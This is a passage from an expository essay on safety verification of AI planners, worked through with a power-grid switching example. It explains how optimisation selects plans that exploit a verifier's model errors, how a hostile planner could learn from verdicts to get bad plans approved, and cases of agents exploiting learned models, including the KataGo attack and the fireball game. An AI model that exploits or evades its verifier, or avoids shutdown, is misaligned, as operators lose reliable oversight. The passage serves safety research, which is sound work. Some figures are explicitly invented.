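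Even if some bad plans pass, the planner may be unlikely to carry one out, because it carries out only one plan. The risk depends on how it picks that plan. Suppose it picks at random from the candidates that pass. Of ten million candidates, about a million pass and ten of those are bad, so it picks a bad one about once in 100,000 times. Of a thousand candidates, about a hundred pass. The chance that a bad one is among them is 0.001, and the chance of then picking it is one in a hundred, which again gives one in 100,000. With random picking, adding candidates doesn't raise the risk, because the number of good plans that pass grows in proportion to the number of bad ones.

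The risk rises only if the plans that the model wrongly accepts also score well on the planner's goal. This may happen when the planner tries to deliver as much power as possible. If the model underestimates how much a line heats up, a plan that uses that line can carry more current before it reaches the predicted limit than a plan that doesn't rely on this error.

To see how much this matters, suppose the power delivered by good passing plans follows a bell curve, and the power delivered by false accepts follows the same curve plus a bonus of either one or three standard deviations. The table compares a planner that picks at random with one that always takes the highest-scoring plan, and gives the chance that each chooses a bad plan. All the figures are invented for illustration.

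| Candidates | At least one is a false accept | Random pick is bad | Best plan is bad, bonus of 1 | Best plan is bad, bonus of 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00008 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.99995 | 0.00001 | 0.0008 | 0.29 |

If false accepts get a bonus of one standard deviation, a search through a million candidates makes the chosen plan about fifty times as likely to be bad as a random pick, but the risk is still only one in 2,000. With a bonus of three standard deviations, the risk is about one in eleven. If the bonus were so large that false accepts always ranked first, the risk would equal the chance that the candidates include at least one false accept. People have this figure in mind when they say that a search will find any hole.

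Searching can instead make the grid safer. If false accepts delivered one standard deviation less power than good plans, the best of a million candidates would be bad only about one time in 13 million. This could happen if the model's worst errors involved inefficient configurations that no planner would want.

The same model can therefore give a risk of one in 100,000 with one planner and nearly one in three with another. Changing the goal from delivering the most power to operating the fewest switches could also change the risk, even if the planner considered the same candidates. An engineer who wants a figure for the component-failure calculation has to estimate it for the model and the planner together.

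Some model errors do not depend on search. Grid operators commonly plan with a simplified "DC" model, which leaves out transmission losses, reactive power and variations in voltage. Baker's *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) shows that this model's solutions never satisfy the full equations for alternating current, so operators have to adjust each one before using it. Johnson and Shin's *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (2026) estimates the smallest adjustment needed on standard test grids. On average, operators would have to adjust generators that make up 15.6 per cent of total capacity, and costs would rise by 1.1 per cent.

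A random solution of the DC model needs repair, as does the best one. Operators can tolerate this error because they expect it every time and have a routine for correcting it, but they have no such routine for an error that affects one plan in a million. Optimisation may still worsen an error that is always present, because the gap between the two sets of equations grows as the system carries more load.

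### Planners that want the check to fail

If a planner were trying to cause an overload and knew where the verifier's model was wrong, it would submit a false accept whenever its candidates included one. It might also construct a bad plan directly, like the attacker who works out a bad input to the one-kilobyte program. Its success would then no longer depend on the number of random candidates.

A hostile planner needs to know something the verifier does not, because a false accept and a good plan are both safe in the verifier's model. It could learn to tell them apart from a better model or from seeing how earlier plans turned out. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is therefore strongest for a planner that is both hostile and better informed than the verifier. Yudkowsky's argument requires less, since a planner with an innocent goal can also end up with false accepts if they happen to serve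 that goal.

A hostile planner can also arise without anyone building it deliberately. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is an informal survey of problems with agents that are part of the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search over a space rich enough to contain agents may turn up a candidate that is itself pursuing a goal and has a reason to look as if it shares its designers' goal. A list of switches is too simple for this to happen, but the possibility is more serious if the plan is a computer program that will control the grid for the next year.

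### Goals that a planner can finish

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI have proposed ways to reduce the pressure on the model. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a specification should be possible to satisfy completely, rather than reward some quantity without limit, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". For the grid, "meet the forecast demand with every line inside its limit" can be satisfied completely, while "deliver as much power as possible" cannot. A planner with the first goal can stop as soon as it finds a plan that passes. If it tries candidates in random order, that plan is effectively a random pick, and the risk stays at one in 100,000.

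This works only if the planner has no other reason to prefer one passing plan to another. An operator will probably also want a cheap plan, and a planner that ranks passing plans by cost will keep searching after it finds one that passes.

The goal also has to be easy enough. Suppose the operator demands so much power that only one candidate in 10,000 passes, instead of one in ten, while one candidate in a million is still a false accept. Then one passing plan in a hundred is bad, even if the planner picks at random. If the demand is more than the real grid can safely carry, every plan that passes is a false accept. A specification that safe plans can barely satisfy selects for model errors as effectively as a planner that optimizes hard.

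Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, devised a compromise between picking an action at random and picking the best one, called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human would likely take, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from the top few per cent. Taylor showed that picking from the top 10 per cent has an expected cost at most 10 times that of picking from the whole distribution, and picking from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times.

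In the grid example, one in 100,000 passing plans is a false accept. Even if all the false accepts deliver enough power to rank in the top 1 per cent, they make up only one in 1,000 of that group. An operator who picks at random from the group therefore has at most a one in 1,000 chance of choosing a false accept, however strongly model errors correlate with high scores.

That would still be too much for an operator who carries out a plan every hour, because it allows almost nine overloads a year. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the starting distribution. If the ordinary plans come from a source that already favours model errors, the factor of 100 multiplies a rate that is already too high.

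### Limits on the planner's choice

Ammann's proposal to require a proof that an answer is the only correct one leaves the planner with at most one bit of choice. This protects against the planner picking the most harmful of several acceptable answers, but it does not necessarily protect against errors in the model.

Many switching plans usually meet the specification, so engineers would have to add a condition to make the answer unique. The natural condition is to ask for the passing plan that delivers the most power. The planner could then prove that its plan was the unique best one in the model, and requiring this proof would stop a hostile planner from choosing among the passing plans. The requirement would still select for model errors, because the plan that does best in the model is the one most likely to benefit from an error.

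Engineers could avoid this by putting all the possible plans in random order before the planner starts and defining the right answer as the first plan on the list that passes. The risk would again be one in 100,000. But an operator could find the same answer by checking about ten plans from the top of the list, so they would have little use for an intelligent planner.

Between one permitted answer and unlimited choice, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the planner's choice can contain. A choice with $b$ bits of information picks from at most $2^b$ options. Suppose the operator fixes those options in advance, and each has a chance of at most $p$ of being a false accept. The chosen plan can be bad only if at least one of the options is, so

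$$\Pr[\text{chosen plan is a false accept}] \le 2^b p.$$

This bound holds whatever the planner's goal or information, even if it has a complete list of the model's errors. If the planner chooses between two options, the risk is at most two in a million. Ten bits of choice allow 1,024 options and raise the bound to about one in 1,000. At twenty bits the bound exceeds 1 and gives no protection, and a planner uses twenty bits just by deciding whether each of twenty lines should be on or off.

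*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the same bound for a problem in statistics. Analysts often choose a hypothesis after looking at the data and then test it on the same data, which makes false patterns look real. If each fixed hypothesis has a probability of at most $\beta$ of misleading the analyst, then a hypothesis chosen from $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possibilities using the data has a probability of at most $|\mathcal{Y}|\beta$ of doing so. In the grid example, the plans correspond to the hypotheses, and the unknown pattern of errors in the world model corresponds to the data.

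The word "fixed" is essential in both cases. Suppose a planner searches ten million candidates and gives the operator a shortlist of two. The operator's choice contains only one bit, but both plans could be false accepts, because the planner has already selected them from the ten million. The bound is safe to use only if the options come from someone other than the planner, or from a random process, without regard to where the model is wrong.

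Dwork and colleagues also prove a more general version, which replaces the number of options with a measure of how strongly the choice depends on the data. The measure is the largest factor by which learning the choice could raise the probability of any particular data set. If that factor is at most $2^k$, the chance of a misleading result also rises by a factor of at most $2^k$. A planner that picks at random among billions of passing plans has $k=0$, so it adds no risk however many plans it considers. A planner that searches a million candidates with a bonus of one standard deviation raises the chance of a bad choice about fiftyfold, so its $k$ must be at least 5.6.

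A planner can also gradually learn where the verifier's model differs from its own by submitting plans and adjusting each one after seeing the verdict on the last. The argument that Dwork and colleagues use for a series of analyses implies that $k$ yes-or-no verdicts can raise the worst-case risk of the next plan by a factor of up to $2^k$. After twenty verdicts, the bound gives no protection against an error that affects one plan in a million. The bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that the planner learns as much as possible from every verdict, and most verdicts will be of little use to it.

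Still, it is a reason to give the planner as little feedback as possible. A verifier that returned the predicted load on every line, to show how narrowly a plan had failed, could reveal more than twenty bits in a single reply. Dwork and colleagues designed a testing procedure to avoid a similar problem. If an analyst's result holds up on fresh data, the procedure returns only a one-bit confirmation. Otherwise, it returns a number with added noise. An operator could likewise return only "accepted" or "rejected" and limit the number of attempts.

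These limits also reduce what the planner can achieve. If an operator draws 1,024 random candidates, about a hundred pass, and on the bell curve used earlier the best of them delivers about 2.5 standard deviations more power than the average passing plan. With ten million candidates, the best plan is about 4.9 standard deviations above average. The smaller search gives about half of that improvement, but it limits the risk to at most about one in 1,000, even if the planner is hostile and knows every error in the model.

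## Whether planners find and use model errors

In the invented figures for the grid, the risk from the same world model was one in 100,000 with one planner and nearly one in three with another. Which figure is more realistic depends on how planners behave. The vulnerability view applies only if the planner can produce plans that the model wrongly accepts, and something steers it towards them more often than chance would. A hostile goal would do that, but so could how the planner scores its plans or how its developers trained it.

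Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly does harm that its developers did not intend, from mistakes, in which the system does not know that its output will do harm. By this test, a planner that ranks a switching plan first because the model overrates it has made a mistake. But this kind of mistake can become more likely as the planner searches harder, so even a planner that is not misaligned may need the precautions of the vulnerability view.

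### The dispute over planners that fool their own evaluators

In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong debated this in a thread called *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* A property is adversarially robust if it holds even when someone is trying to break it. The person who started the thread saw no clear reason to require this, because if an AI system is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a serious mistake elsewhere.

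One participant answered that "The planning module of the agent will try to break alignment". They described an agent made of three neural networks: one that predicts what each action would lead to, one that suggests promising actions, and one that rates the outcomes. The agent searches through many sequences of actions and takes the one with the best-rated outcome. If the rating network rates a few bad outcomes far too highly, a thorough search will tend to select them. The participant exempted language models, which had no such planning module, but that exemption is less convincing now that companies use reinforcement learning to train them to carry out long tasks.

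Another participant replied that competent agents don't consider every conceivable plan and accept whichever impresses them most. People, for example, build on methods that have worked before and avoid those likely to mislead them, such as paying someone to write the most convincing-looking plan possible. The two then argued about an agent that has learned to value diamonds but would mistake certain fakes for real ones. The second participant argued that this agent would study geology, because training rewarded it for getting diamonds, and would have no particular reason to look for fakes that would fool it.

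The first participant thought that training could supply the reason. Suppose the action network finds a flaw in the rating network every 100 training steps, and human feedback takes 50 steps to correct it. Training rewards the trick during those 50 steps. The correction changes the rating network but doesn't penalize the action network's habit of trying tricks, so the next flaw reinforces that habit. The second participant replied that tricks would bring no net reward while honest methods kept gaining, so the habit would lose its influence. The first later gave a simpler example. If the rating network overvalues blue diamonds, training pushes the agent harder towards blue ones, and if the agent then finds a bucket of blue paint, it may well use it.

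Some invented figures show how quickly training could do this. In the grid example, one in 100,000 accepted plans is a false accept. Developers keep the 1 per cent of accepted plans with the highest predicted power, train the planner to propose more like them, and repeat. If false accepts keep an advantage of one standard deviation in every round, they would make up about 7 per cent of the planner's accepted plans after four rounds and nearly half after five. With the same advantage, a single search through a million candidates gave a risk of only one in 2,000. Results from the real grid would interrupt this process, but only if the operators carried out enough of the plans to see the overloads.

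Whether a planner exploits errors in the grid model depends a lot on how it produces its plans. A program that scores ten million switching plans and keeps the best fits the first participant's description exactly. The reply assumes a planner that aims for good results on the real grid and has some idea of where its model is wrong. Such a planner might avoid plans that look too good, but Dalrymple and colleagues intend their design to work with planners whose internals nobody understands, so engineers can't count on having one like this.

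### Planning for an opponent or avoiding one

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that an advanced AI and its human operators should by design never come into conflict. Under this principle, if an AI has an off-switch, its designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to defend it. If they don't want the AI on the Internet, they should build one that would not try to get there, and disconnect it anyway as a fallback. Yudkowsky, who helped to found Arbital, did much to bring the security mindset into AI safety, but he did not conclude that people should build hostile planners and guard them well.

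Engineers build a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts, but nobody runs a reactor expecting the core to melt and the shell to hold. By contrast, a design that relies on an AI searching for an escape and finding none depends on people anticipating every escape, and the search may cover options they never thought of.

By this standard, a verifier works well as an outer layer of protection but poorly as the main plan for safety. Arbital says, however, that nobody knows how to follow the principle in general, because the searches people want an AI to run tend to include unwanted ones. For example, a sufficiently capable AI looking for ways to fetch coffee will also look for ways to avoid a shutdown, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Similarly, an honest grid planner that searches for high output is partly searching for the model's errors.

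Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objected in 2023 to borrowing intuitions from computer security. He argued that most fields are unlike security, and that machine learning has too many peculiarities for the analogy to be a safe guide. His main reason was that training has no opponent. A defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks on a computer will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time faces no such attacker, and the training process will not change to defeat it. Users do try to trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules, but ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would trick it. People aren't perfectly robust either, since extreme pain or exhaustion can make almost anyone act badly, and they mostly try to avoid such situations.

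Pope's argument is a good reply to anyone who demands that an AI's values survive every possible input. It is weaker for world models, because Pope was discussing how to give an AI good values, and a verifier is meant for cases where nobody is sure the AI has them. His figure of 99 per cent also holds only if nothing adapts to the check. In the invented training rounds above, the planner adapted even though nothing was plotting against the verifier. Pope also accepted that a bad enough failure of training could produce a hostile AI.

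*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes when a main AI system might exploit a helper system that trains or checks it. Exploitation is more likely if the main system has an incentive, for instance because training rewards it for a high score from the helper, or if it has situational awareness, meaning it understands its own circumstances. The risk also depends on how much computing power the main system can use for an attack and on what it knows about the helper. It might have only a rough idea of how the helper works, be able to query it, or have its complete code.

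FAR.AI's researchers rated the risk as high for systems that learn from a helper model's scores, and as low to medium for systems that imitate people or that a helper model only audits. They added that an audit also exerts some pressure if its results affect training. On the grid, developers who never trained the planner on the verifier's verdicts might still scrap the versions the verifier rejected most often, and so select for planners that get past it.

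### Planners that exploited a learned model

Ha and Schmidhuber gave a well-known early example in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to predict a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, and then trained an agent entirely inside the network's predictions. In some runs, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but these movements had no such effect in the real game.

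The researchers made the model's predictions more random so that the agent could not rely on exploiting its errors. With very little randomness, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. At the best setting, it survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. The low-randomness results exaggerate the exploitation, because at that setting the model's monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did. Still, the agent had no hostile goal and did not know it was inside a model.

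Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found something similar with a simulated robot arm that has to move a cube to a target. Their planner is a neural network that revises a plan of 25 actions several times, each time using the outcome predicted by a world model. They trained the planner by calculating how small changes to each action would alter the prediction, while keeping the world model fixed. When they inspected the planner's failures, they found that one of their two world models predicted successful grasps, with the cube attached to the arm, where the gripper had missed.

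Sommer and Schilling point out that a better search could not have fixed this, so they changed the model. They ran the planner, collected the results, including the failures, and used them to retrain first the world model and then the planner. Success on the task rose from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent with the model that had predicted false grasps, which cut failures by about a third, and from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with the other model, which cut them by more than half. Some of the improvement may have come from having more data, but the false grasps also became much rarer. They did not disappear, and Sommer and Schilling do not know how to predict when the problem will return.

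The new planner was the best one tested, even before the retraining. The strongest conventional planner scored outcomes in the same way and succeeded 80.0 and 75.3 per cent of the time with the two models. Anyone who compared only success rates would have chosen the planner that exploited the model. The conventional planner ran the model 9,000 times for each decision, while the new one ran it only nine times because most of its search had taken place during training. Limiting the number of candidates at the time of use would not have restricted that earlier search.

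### Planners that showed little sign of exploitation

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, looked for exploitation of model errors and found little. Their planner takes five candidate plans from a trained policy, improves each one slightly, carries out the first action of the best plan, and then plans again from the new situation. They compared predicted with actual reward over thirty episodes of Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright, and found small differences. They suggest this is because the planner looked only a short way ahead and constant replanning made up for errors in the model.

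This is evidence against exploitation, which would have produced high predictions and low rewards. It would be stronger evidence if the planner had been good at the task. That version averaged 147 points out of a possible 1,000, so the model was mostly right in predicting that the planner would do badly. Spieler and Behnke also warn that their models of other tasks may be less accurate. On some of those tasks, looking further ahead or optimising for longer made performance worse, and they suspect model errors were the reason.

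*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compares planners more directly. A simulated robot plans with a model learned entirely from recorded data, driving to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Two standard planners draw thousands of random action sequences and refine the best. Younger's planner starts with a smaller random search, then uses the model's gradients to improve the plan step by step. He was concerned that a gradient-based optimiser would find more of the plans that the model overrated.

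The new planner apparently did not exploit model errors more than the standard planners did. For planners that looked ten steps ahead, predicted reward exceeded actual reward by 2.05 to 2.19 on average, and the new planner fell within the range of the standard ones. At thirty steps the gap was 2.41 to 2.56, and again the new planner was not detectably worse. These gaps are sizeable, given that the new planner earned only about 1.3 in an average episode on the easier course. Younger attributes them to the part of the model that estimates rewards beyond the end of the plan, which he trained to lean towards the better outcomes in the data. That bias affects every planner, but all of them might also have exploited the model to a similar degree.

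The experiment also came close to measuring false accepts. The model predicted the robot's distance from the nearest hazard, and every planner looked for high-reward plans that kept a safe distance by the model's predictions. Most planners hit a hazard within ten steps about once in every 2,000 steps at which the plan met this condition, and about once in every 30 at which it did not. Between 93 and 98 per cent of each planner's violations followed a plan that the model had marked as unsafe. In those cases the planner had found no safe plan, and Younger had given the robot no backup controller.

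His results also allow a rough test of whether more search finds more errors. With 512 sequences per round, the two standard planners had 11 violations without a warning in 1,440 episodes. With 128 times as many sequences, they had 20. The vulnerability view predicts an increase, but with such small numbers this one could easily be chance. Even if the increase is real, violations less than doubled when the search grew 128-fold.

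### Why the results differ

The studies used the model in quite different ways:

| Study | Length of imagined run | Correction from the real task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber | About 2,100 steps at most | Every step | Tricks that worked only in the model |
| Sommer and Schilling | 25 actions | None during a plan | Imagined grasps that missed |
| Spieler and Behnke | 15 steps | Every step | Small gap between prediction and reward |
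| Younger | 10 to 30 steps | Every step | Similar optimism for all planners |

A longer imagined run gives errors more time to build up and gives the planner more chances to benefit from one. Replanning helps a robot that misses a grasp, because it can look again and see that the cube is still on the table. But Ha and Schmidhuber's agent saw the real game at every step and still failed, because it had learned its habits in the model and new observations did not change them. A verifier that approves an hour of grid switching at once is closer to the robot arm. Shorter plans would let operators compare the loads with the predictions after each step, although that would not help if the first step tripped a line.

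The amount of data probably matters too. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) argues that exploitation concentrates where a model has seen few examples, and tries to repair the model there by comparing pairs of imagined runs and marking the more realistic one. The comparison has to be about realism because someone asked which run does better in a maze may choose one that goes through a wall. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 comparisons aimed at the model's uncertain spots raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, while the same number spread evenly raised it to 93.2 per cent. A program that knew the true rules made the comparisons, so people might do worse. *RENEW* also measured only the model's errors, and did not test whether a planner still exploited them.

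Spieler and Behnke started their planner from a policy's usual actions, which kept it close to situations the model had been trained on. Younger trained the estimate of later rewards only on actions that appeared in the data. Sommer and Schilling also kept each action within the normal range, yet the false grasps still occurred, perhaps because a grasp that narrowly misses consists of ordinary movements. For a grid, the dangerous situations may be the ones missing from the data. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) notes in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* that safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data.

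Differences in search strength may explain some of the rest. Sommer and Schilling trained their planner against one fixed model, whereas Dream-MPC made a single small improvement to each of five plans. Younger's optimiser did more optimisation than Dream-MPC, but it made local improvements to a plan that a random search had already found.

The researchers also measured different things. Sommer and Schilling examined individual failures, while the other two 2026 studies looked for exploitation in average rewards. An error that ruined one plan in a hundred would be noticeable among the failures but would barely change the average reward. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, and even Younger's comparison of horizons used a different model for each horizon.

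### What small control tasks leave out

All of these planners had an incentive to exploit the model, since their developers trained or ran them to score well in it. FAR.AI's other conditions were mostly absent, as no planner understood that it was being checked or had a goal beyond its task. The experiments are therefore evidence about errors that planners find while doing their tasks, but they provide almost no evidence about a planner that aims to get a bad plan approved.

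FAR.AI's own example of a deliberate attack involves a much stronger system, KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent to beat it, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version. KataGo became harder to beat when it searched more positions before each move, but the attack still worked when it searched ten million. The attack also worked against two other Go programs, which suggests that a second world model might share the first one's errors. A world model for a grid differs from a Go program, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model has no exploitable errors just because it is very good on average.

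Greater capability could also make a planner safer. The planners in the control tasks knew nothing about the world beyond what they had learned from the model or its training data, so they could not recognise when a grasp had missed. A planner with wider knowledge might see that the verifier's model was wrong about a plan. It could then discard the plan, report the error or submit the plan anyway, depending on its goal.

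## How accurate the model must be under each view

Nobody can yet predict what a capable planner will do when it finds an error in the verifier's model, so an operator might want a model accurate enough to be safe with any planner. How accurate that is depends on which error the operator measures. The relevant measure is the model's average error on plans from a stated source under the component-failure view, and its maximum error on any plan within the planner's reach under the vulnerability view.

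### Average and maximum error

A grid model could correctly predict the probability of a line overload for every candidate plan except one in a million, to which it assigns a probability of 0 when an overload is certain. If the error on a plan is the difference between the predicted and true probabilities, this model has an average error of one in a million and a maximum error of 1.

A second model understates the overload probability of every plan by one in a million. Its average error is the same as the first model's, but its maximum error is one in a million. An operator who draws plans at random runs the same extra risk with either model. An opponent who knows the errors can cause an overload every time if the operator uses the first model, but can add only one in a million to the predicted risk if the operator uses the second.

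Most planners fall between picking plans at random and knowing the model's errors perfectly. If a planner is at most $C$ times as likely as the original source to produce any given plan, the model's average error on the planner's plans is at most $C$ times its average error on the source's plans. For a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent, $C$ is 100. For an opponent that always submits the one bad plan among a million equally likely ones, $C$ is a million, and the low average error gives no protection. An operator who knows only the average error therefore also needs a limit on $C$, while one who knows the maximum error doesn't need to know anything about the planner.

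### A bound that holds for any planner

The formula in the footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues, which gives an $n$-step plan a chance of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ of staying safe, also holds against an opponent if its error figure is a maximum. To prove this, we need a measure of how far apart two probabilistic predictions are. The total variation distance between distributions $p$ and $q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event $E$:

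$$d_{TV}(p,q)=\max_E |p(E)-q(E)|.$$

Suppose the model gives a line a 0.001 chance of tripping after some action, and the true chance is 0.003. The distance between the two distributions is 0.002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) instead uses their overlap, which is the sum of the smaller probability for each outcome. Here the overlap is 0.001 for tripping plus 0.997 for staying in service, or 0.998. The overlap is always 1 minus the distance.

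Now suppose that the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state is at most $d$ in every state and for every action. A run of $n$ steps is a sequence of states and actions, and its probability is a product with two factors per step. One is the planner's probability of choosing the action given the history so far, $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$. The other is the probability of the next state, which is $w(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)$ in reality and $m(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)$ in the model. The first factor is the same in both, because the same planner sees the same history. The overlap between the real and the predicted distribution over whole runs is therefore at least

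$$\sum_{\text{runs}}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid h_i)\,\min\big(w(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i),\,m(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)\big)\;\ge\;(1-d)^n.$$

To see why the last inequality holds, start with the final step. Whatever the action, the smaller probabilities add up to at least $1-d$ over the possible next states, and the planner's probabilities add up to 1 over the possible actions. The final step therefore contributes a factor of at least $1-d$, and the same argument applies to each earlier step. Since model and reality agree on at least $(1-d)^n$ of the total probability, the predicted and true chances of a violation can differ by at most

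$$1-(1-d)^n.$$

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved this bound for systems in which nobody chooses the actions, and noted that it extends to planners if the condition holds for every choice. With $d = 1/10{,}000$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the prediction can be off by up to 0.095, so a plan that cannot fail in the model has at least a 0.905 chance of staying safe in reality, matching the footnote. The bound still holds for a planner that knows every error in the model, because that knowledge changes only the factors $\pi$, which drop out of the proof.

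If $d$ is an average over ordinary plans, the proof fails, because the planner may target the states and actions where the overlap is zero. For the first grid model, the average error would suggest a risk of one in a million for a single-step plan, even though an opponent's plan is certain to cause an overload. Both views can use the same formula, but the component-failure view usually uses an average for $d$, and only a maximum is safe against an opponent.

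No smaller bound would hold in general. In Bian and Abate's example, a model assumes that a system never fails, but the real system fails with probability $d$ at each step. After $n$ steps, the prediction is off by exactly $1-(1-d)^n$. In other cases, the bound can be well above the actual error. In a made-up weather forecast, they divided a continuous humidity scale into 1,000 levels and calculated the chance of two consecutive rainy days in the next three. The error bound was 0.003, but the result, 0.3654, was only 0.0004 below the exact answer.

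### What "every state" requires

The bound is hard to meet because "every state" includes real states that the model represents as the same state. A grid model with no variable for voltage makes the same forecast at a normal voltage as at one that will almost certainly trip the generators. Its maximum error is close to 1, even if it predicts line loads perfectly at normal voltages. The cart model that left out a wall also had a maximum error of 1.

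Total variation distance also treats a near miss as a complete miss. If the model predicts that a line will be at 81 per cent of its limit and the line is really at 82 per cent, the distance takes its maximum value. Bian and Abate's theorem allows the predicted state to differ from the real one, as long as both carry the same label, such as "overloaded" or "not overloaded", and continue to behave alike to within $d$.

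They also show that a looser condition from earlier work is unsafe. On the grid, this would mean checking only that the model puts each line's load in the right broad band. The model might predict a load at the bottom of the band, from which the line never overloads, when the real load is at the top, from which the line always overloads at the next step. That first prediction would pass the check, but two steps into the plan the predicted chance of an overload would be 0 when the true chance was 1.

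### Ranking plans in the wrong order

A planner also uses the model to decide which plan is better. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), call a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. Let $J_w(\pi)$ be the total reward a policy $\pi$ can expect in reality, and $J_m(\pi)$ the total it can expect in the model. The model is exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

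$$J_w(\pi)>J_w(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_m(\pi')>J_m(\pi).$$

The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable when a planner has many policies to choose from. Suppose the planner can slightly adjust the probability of every action in every state. At any policy, one direction of adjustment raises the real reward fastest, and one direction, possibly the same, raises the predicted reward fastest. If these directions differ, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other, so the model ranks the policies before and after that step in the wrong order. Avoiding this requires the two directions to agree everywhere, and the paper shows that the model must then rank all policies in order of their real reward. The only other exception is the degenerate case where all policies do equally well in the model or in reality. Limiting the planner to policies that are almost optimal, or almost deterministic,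 doesn't help.

The theorem doesn't cover a planner that chooses from a fixed list of switching plans, because such a planner cannot adjust its plans gradually. The researchers found no general guarantee for finite lists either, but their counterexample is harmless, since every possible model ranks its three policies in the same, correct order. A good enough model will rank a finite list correctly. If every predicted value is within $B$ of the true one, the model cannot reverse the order of two plans whose true values differ by $2B$ or more.

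An inversion is also not always a safety violation. The model may rank two plans in the wrong order when both keep every line within its limit, which costs the operator a little money. Conversely, a model that halves every plan's overload probability ranks the plans perfectly by safety, but a verifier that relies on it will pass plans with up to twice the permitted risk. The researchers doubt that small, rare inversions matter much for safety. Their theorem is good evidence that an optimiser will nearly always have some error to gain from, but it does not show how large the gain is, how hard the error is to find or whether it leads to a false accept.

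### How far ahead a planner can look

The researchers therefore also study larger inversions, in which one policy outperforms another by more than some tolerance $t$ in the model but underperforms it by more than $t$ in reality. They assume that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that a reward's weight is multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. The effective horizon, $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly how many steps ahead matter, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

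Lobel and Parr had already found the largest possible error in a policy's predicted total. For a model with maximum error $d$ that has the right rewards, it is

$$B = h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)d}.$$

An inversion larger than $t$ needs two policies on which model and reality disagree by more than $2t$ in total. Since they can disagree by at most $B$ on each, no such inversion exists if $B \le t$. Solving $B = t$ for $h$ gives the safe horizon:

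$$H=\frac{(1+t)+\sqrt{(1-t)^2+4t/d}}{2}.$$

For $t = 0.1$, the safe horizon is about 10.6 steps when $d = 0.001$ and about 100.6 when $d = 0.00001$. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about tenfold. A simpler rule, which is always conservative, is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{t/d}$.

This square root comes from the way rewards add up, not from facing an opponent. By step $k$, the probability that the model has diverged from reality can be about $kd$, and divergence can reduce the reward at that step by up to one unit. The total loss over $h$ steps therefore grows roughly as $h^2d$. A violation counts only once in a run, so the error in its predicted probability grows roughly as $nd$. Both results hold for any planner, because $d$ is a maximum in both.

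The tolerance matters too. A fixed $t$ of 0.1 becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because the planner can earn up to 100 units over a horizon of 100 steps but only ten over a horizon of ten. If the operator instead tolerates inversions of up to a tenth of the maximum total reward, setting $B = 0.1h$ removes the square root:

| Maximum error per step | Steps until the violation probability can be off by 0.1 | Safe horizon, tolerance 0.1 | Safe horizon, tolerance a tenth of the total |
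|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 105 | 10.6 | 112 |
| 0.00001 | 10,535 | 100.6 | 11,112 |

The second column applies to a verifier that checks only whether a violation is unlikely enough. Its requirement is much less demanding than the square-root rule, but the model's error must still be small in every state the planner can reach.

### Checking shorter plans

The model can be less accurate if each approval covers only a short period of operation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system's output for a limited time, after which operations stop or move to a safe mode unless the system passes a new check. With a maximum error of 0.0001 per step, the bound for a ten-step plan is 0.001.

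A hundred such plans still contain a thousand steps, and their bounds add up to about 0.1, roughly the same as the bound for one long plan. If a single surprise is enough to overload a line, shortening the plans doesn't reduce the risk from chance errors. Shorter plans do help when harm takes longer to develop, because each new check starts from the measured state of the grid instead of a predicted one.

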